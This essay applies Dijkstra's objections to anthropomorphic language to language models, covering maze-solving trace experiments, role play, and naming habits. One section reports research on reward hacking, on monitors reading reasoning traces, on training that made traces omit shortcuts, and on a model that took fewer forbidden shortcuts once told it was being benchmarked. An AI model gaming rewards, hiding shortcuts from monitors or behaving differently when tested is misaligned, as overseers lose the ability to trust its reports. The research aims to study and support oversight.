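A proof about an AI system requires an exact description of that system. But people, including those who build language models, mostly describe the models in human words, such as "thinks", "reasons", "knows" and "wants". Dijkstra believed that such words harmed programming. He gave his reasons in *On anthropomorphism in science* (EWD936), his 1985 talk to philosophers, and again in 1988 in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (EWD1036).

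### Three objections to human words

Dijkstra's first objection was that human words explain nothing. In his simplified history of physics, a stone falls because it wants to reach the centre of the earth, and a heavier stone weighs more because it is more eager to get there. Then Galileo found that heavier stones do not fall faster, so the heavier stone had to be called lazier as well. This kind of explanation predicts nothing because it can be adjusted to fit any result.

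Although Dijkstra didn't say so, his joke matches Newton's explanation if its human words are given formulas, and the words are then harmless. Suppose "eagerness" means the force on a stone, which is its mass m times a constant g, and "laziness" means its resistance to acceleration, which is m. The acceleration is then m × g / m = g, the same for every stone.

His second objection was that a human word brings connotations the speaker cannot control. At the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, he had watched a film of amoebae shot through a microscope. For a long time it showed only grey blots drifting. Then one amoeba began to divide, the two halves pulled at the thread between them, and when it broke, a hundred scientists sighed with relief. They had all felt how much the halves "wanted" to get loose. Dijkstra thought that any likeness between a person and a thing is negligible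 beside the differences, so most of what a human word suggests about the thing will be wrong.

The third objection concerns programming itself. Dijkstra once entered a lecture hall, heard two components of a computer network described in a sentence that began "When this guy wants to talk to that guy", and left. Such a sentence encourages operational reasoning, because listeners who identify with a component imagine one event after another, as in their own lives.

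Suppose one component sends ten messages and another receives them. The second can never have received more messages than the first has sent, but otherwise the ten sends and ten receipts can happen in any order. There are 16,796 such orders, and with 20 messages there are about 6.6 billion. Someone who imagines being the receiver will picture only a few of them. Dijkstra would have written s for the number of messages sent and r for the number received, and shown that r ≤ s always holds. It holds at the start, when both are 0. Sending a message raises s, so it still holds. The program allows a receipt only when r < s, and a receipt raises r by one, so it holds then too. This argument covers every order and any number of messages.

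Dijkstra also distrusted "cause" and "effect", because he thought people had got these ideas from their own deliberate acts. In 1988 he proposed that university departments fine anyone who described a program in human terms, and he expected the fines to fund two scholarships in the first semester. Undergraduates would pay 25 cents, graduate students 50 cents and professors five dollars.

### Bugs and submarines

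Dijkstra wanted programmers to say "error" instead of "bug", partly because "bug" suggests an insect that crept in while the programmer was not looking, when the programmer made the mistake. A current equivalent is "hallucination". Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) give it as an example of human language for a model's confident false answers in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*. The word makes the falsehood sound like something that happened to the model, and draws attention away from the people who chose its training data and rewards.

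The word "error" fits trained models less well than it fits written programs. Nobody sets a model's weights by hand, so often no single decision is to blame. Calling an output an error also assumes a specification of what the output should be. A wrong date is clearly an error, but people may disagree about whether a tactless letter is one.

In *The threats to computing science* (1984), Dijkstra criticised Alan Turing for looking for criteria to settle whether machines can think, a question he considered about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. The comparison is his most quoted remark on the subject, and he repeated it in the 1985 talk.

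Submarines travel under water very well, and whether we call this swimming depends on how we use the word. An engineer needs to know how deep the submarine can go. Dijkstra's remark therefore doesn't imply that machines cannot think, or that they think badly. Turing held a similar view of the question of whether machines can think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that he replaced it with a question people could test: whether an interrogator could tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both.

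The choice of word matters more when people draw conclusions from it. Someone might, for example, wrongly infer from "swims" that a submarine gets tired. Current language models are a good test of whether people make this kind of mistake, because developers call some of the models' output "reasoning".

### A maze solver trained on the wrong traces

Many models now write a reasoning trace before their final answer, which makes the answer more accurate. Developers often train them by rewarding correct answers, whatever the trace contains. The company DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in its model R1, which had written "aha", a word people use when they suddenly realise something, partway through a trace.

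Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop treating such texts as records of thought. A person who says "aha" is usually reporting a change that has already happened. In R1, they argue, the only difference between one step of the calculation and the next is that the text has one more word. This argument is a little hasty, because something in the earlier calculation must have made "aha" a likely word, and only experiments can show whether it resembles an insight.

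Traces in English are hard to check, so in *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on traces that a program could check. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a search method that extends Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. For each cell, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows to the goal. If the search took four steps to reach a cell that is three columns and two rows from the goal, that cell scores 4 + 5 = 9. A* continues from the cell with the lowest score. Each line of the trace records a cell that the search has found or finished with, so a checker can replay the trace and detect any illegal step.

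The team trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. One model saw only mazes and solutions, and another also saw the A* traces. A third saw each maze with its correct solution but with the trace from a different maze. All three trained on mazes without loops. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each kind for which the model found a valid path:

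| Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| No loops, many short dead ends | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| No loops, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Caves with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

Differences of two or three points could be chance, but traces clearly helped, and traces from the wrong maze helped about as much as correct ones. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given. A second set of models was trained on mazes with loops. On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained on swapped traces found a path in 89.1 percent of cases, compared with 56.2 percent for the model trained on correct traces.

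Valmeekam and colleagues then mixed correct and swapped traces in a smaller training set. Accuracy fell when a few traces were swapped and recovered when nearly all were. They conclude that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than what the traces mean.

They also trained the models further, rewarding only correct paths. The accuracy of the model that had learned from correct traces of mazes with loops rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. A developer who looked only at the answers would have thought the model was getting better at searching.

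People also take the length of a trace as a sign of effort. A model trained on complicated mazes often failed on an empty grid, where A* needs almost no search, and in many cases kept generating text until it reached its length limit.

### How much the maze results show

Valmeekam and colleagues use a strict standard: a trace is invalid if even one of its hundreds of steps is wrong. A trace of 2,000 tokens has about 400 steps. If each step is right 99.95 percent of the time, then by the formula p^N, which Dijkstra used for programs with many parts, 82 percent of such traces are entirely right. On mazes without loops, 97.7 percent of the first model's correct answers followed a valid trace. These models had learned to imitate A* very closely on familiar mazes.

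The imitation got worse on harder problems. In a separate experiment, 87.9 percent of correct answers had a valid trace when the problems were as long as those in training, compared with 51.8 percent for the longest problems. If the error rate per step had stayed the same, the extra length would have lowered the figure only to about 78 percent.

The swapped traces show that a trace can improve accuracy without describing how the model found the answer, but they do not show that this is true of every trace. A large language model learns from a great deal of human writing in which the explanation does lead to the conclusion. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces may sometimes mean what they appear to mean, but deny that users can rely on this.

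Their group found a similar disconnect in existing language models that it trained further to answer questions. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that a small Llama model wrote a correct trace followed by a wrong answer in up to 5.5 percent of cases on one set of questions, 51.8 percent on another and 94.8 percent on a third. Because the range is so wide, a user can tell little about the answer from a correct trace without knowing how the model does on that kind of question.

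Readers seem to draw the conclusion anyway. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which people judged answers they could not check themselves. Those who also saw the trace, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept a wrong answer than those who saw only the answer. This is a measurable example of the harm behind Dijkstra's second objection, because people trust text that looks like careful thought as they would trust a careful thinker.

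### What a monitor can learn from a trace

A trace may be useful evidence even if it is a poor explanation. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to monitor another for reward hacking, or getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by making a test pass without fixing the program. The monitor caught far more reward hacking when it could read the agent's traces than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, even when it was a weaker model than the agent.

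*State over Tokens* (2025) helps to explain why traces can carry such information. A language model computes one token at a time, and each new calculation starts from the text so far. The model can keep an intermediate result for later use by writing it into the text. For example, a model that adds 7, 5 and 8 can write 12 and then use the 12 to reach 20. The paper therefore distinguishes the state of the calculation, which the tokens carry, from the English that a reader sees in them, and the two need not agree. In principle, a model could write "therefore" whenever a running total was odd and "however" whenever it was even, while a reader would take the words only as parts of an argument.

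Traces often omit influences that can change an answer without intermediate results. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its trace mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. These results are compatible with those of Baker and colleagues, because a hint can change an answer in a single round of calculation, whereas a shortcut in a long coding task usually takes several steps.

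Training can also remove information from traces. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's traces. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent, while words about shortcuts in the traces became 61 percent less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run that left the traces out of the scoring, the frequency of words about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

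If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A monitor would have lost much of the information in the traces, but not all of it. Suppose one solution in ten is a shortcut and the traces of proper solutions never mention one. If a trace mentions no shortcut, the probability that its solution is a shortcut falls from 10 percent to 1.2 percent at the start of the run, and to 3.9 percent at the end.

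A trace that mentioned a shortcut lost points, so the training program changed the weights to make such traces rarer. It had less effect on the shortcuts themselves, which could still earn a reward. This explains the result without assuming that the model wanted to hide its shortcuts, as the phrase "learned to hide" would imply.

Kambhampati and colleagues advise against relying on traces to monitor models where safety is critical. They would judge a model only by checking its solutions, and let developers optimise traces for accuracy even if they no longer looked like language. They note that DeepSeek's first version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and that training it to write readable English made its answers worse. Ibrahim and Cheng likewise see promise in methods that pass a model's internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words.

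Checking the solution is the better method where it is possible, as with a path through a maze. But people who monitor agents often have no checker for the harm they are looking for, so a readable trace with known gaps is worth some loss of accuracy to them. They may soon lose that trace. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) repeats a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual written sequence.

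### Convenience, names and habits

Programmers used human words for machines long before language models existed. Wheeler (2013), in *Don’t anthropomorphize computers, they hate that*, defends the habit as convenient. Human languages developed for talking about people, so "the program got confused" is much shorter than an exact account of how the program took a path its programmer had not expected. Wheeler sees no problem as long as speaker and listener know what the sentence stands for.

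Some programmers call it an unproductive ritual to keep separate vocabularies for people and machines. When a compiler reports that it cannot find a file, they want to ask where it looked and why it looked there. Both questions have exact answers, namely the list of directories it searched and the instruction that supplied the list.

This works because a technical word can replace the human one at any time. With a language model, this replacement often fails. If a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model produces more text, and the experiments with hints show that this text may leave out what changed the answer.

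The AI researcher Drew McDermott had warned his own field about this in 1976, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Researchers were giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, which he called wishful mnemonics. He suggested renaming such a part G0034 to see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. McDermott traced the habit to ordinary programming, where naming a part after its purpose is good practice, and he mentioned structured programming, the movement Dijkstra had helped start. The name SORT is accurate if the routine meets the specification of sorting, but nobody had a specification of understanding that could be used to check the name UNDERSTAND.

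Kambhampati and colleagues apply McDermott's test by writing "intermediate tokens" instead of "reasoning trace". The neutral name makes it less surprising that tokens from the wrong maze help.

Ibrahim and Cheng measured how common human language has become in research. They used a method that hides the word for a system, such as "the model", and asks a language model which pronoun would fit in its place. The score is

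log(P(he or she) / P(it)).

If "he" or "she" has a probability of 0.3 and "it" has a probability of 0.1, the score is log 3, and because this is positive, the sentence counts as anthropomorphic. In January 2023, 34 percent of computer science abstracts that mentioned a system, network or model had at least one such sentence, and by December 2024, 40 percent did. Among abstracts about language models, the share rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent. Longer abstracts would also raise these figures, since one such sentence is enough for an abstract to count.

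They object to relying on comparisons with people by default, for example by testing models mainly with exams designed for people. They do not want to ban such comparisons, which have suggested useful methods, including asking a model to work step by step.

In their September 2026 overview, Freire and colleagues compare attributing understanding to fluent text with seeing faces in clouds, and call it linguistic pareidolia. People had already attributed understanding to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever reply that the impression soon wore off with ELIZA but persists with current models. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance might make the illusion stronger. They sort 21 concerns into five groups, and recommend describing each capacity a system has demonstrated instead of asking whether it has a mind.

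One danger they mention is that people who see human qualities in machines may begin to think of people as machines. Dijkstra had complained of this in 1985. He thought enthusiasts for computer-assisted learning treated pupils like Pavlov's dog, and added that this was unfair even to dogs.

Two other defences do not depend on convenience. *There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking* reports the view that human words suit language models because the models imitate people. This is a fair reason to expect some human words to fit, but the maze models imitated A* and could still drift from it. Goedecke argues on moral grounds that we should use more human language when in doubt, because people have often been wrong to deny that others had feelings. Dijkstra's argument does not answer this, because it concerns what helps people reason about programs, not how people should treat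 them.

### When nobody can read the program

In his third objection, Dijkstra assumed that programmers had a better method than imagining executions. They could reason from the program text, as in the proof that r ≤ s. A trained model has no such text, and researchers have drawn useful proofs from the weights only for very small models. Avoiding the word "wants" does not by itself give anyone a way to reason about all of a large model's possible outputs.

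In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. Such a belief is easy to define because we know how a thermostat works, but for the same reason we hardly need to talk about it. He thought that such descriptions had to help people understand a machine, predict what it would do, or repair it, and that they were most useful for machines whose structure we know very incompletely.

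According to Freire and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that some systems are easiest to predict and explain if we treat them as if they had beliefs and desires. He called this taking the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will take an undefended queen, without seeing its code, by assuming that it wants to win and knows how the pieces move. Dijkstra would have objected that the program's designer should know more than its opponent does. However, the developers of a language model are often in much the same position as the opponent.

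They have one other source of knowledge, the training process. The explanation of Google's unmentioned shortcuts relied only on what the scoring had rewarded, not on the weights or any human motive. Like the arguments Dijkstra preferred, it does not follow individual executions. But it gives only a tendency, and no one could have used it to predict that 36.4 percent of the shortcuts would go unmentioned.

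Dijkstra's first two objections still apply in full. "Wants" explains nothing if it fits whatever the model does, and the word's unwanted connotations are harder to resist when the model writes fluent English. A human word is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. It is worth using if it predicts something new that could turn out to be false, and if a plainer description would not have predicted the same thing. "The model recognises tests" met this standard, at least tentatively, when Claude Fable 5.2 took far fewer forbidden shortcuts after a sentence told it that the task was part of a benchmark.

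### Has the model thought of an object?

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds use a guessing game as an example in *Role play with large language models* (2023). A user asks a model to think of an object, then asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is it alive?" (no) and "Is it smaller than a car?" (yes). After 20 questions the user gives up, and the model names an object that fits all its answers.

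It seems natural to say that the model thought of the object at the start. For a person, this would imply that the object was settled before the first question. We can test whether the same is true of a model by saving the conversation just before the end and having the model name the object several times from there. If it had settled on an object, it should name the same one every time.

Shanahan and colleagues instead describe the model as playing the part of someone who has thought of an object. At each point it produces text that such a person might write. Under this description the model need not have settled on an object, so it should name different objects on different occasions, all consistent with the earlier answers. They report that it does.

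A few repetitions are enough to tell the descriptions apart. Suppose four objects fit the answers equally well and the model picks one at random each time. The probability of getting the same object in all five attempts is 4 × (1/4)^5, or one in 256. If the model named a stapler five times in a row, "it had thought of a stapler" would be a much better description than role play with no object chosen in advance. The test only works if several objects fit the answers, because both descriptions predict the same object when only one fits.

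The result can differ for a model that writes a reasoning trace. Suppose the trace before the first question contains the words "I will choose a stapler" and remains part of the text from which the model computes its later answers. We should then expect "stapler" each time, because the model can use the recorded choice whenever it computes an answer. "It has thought of an object" is now a good prediction, and anyone can check that the recorded choice is the reason by changing "stapler" to "teapot" in the trace and asking again.

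Some services delete earlier traces from the conversation before the model answers the next message. The stored choice is then gone by the second question, so we should expect the model to name different objects again, even though it wrote "stapler" earlier.
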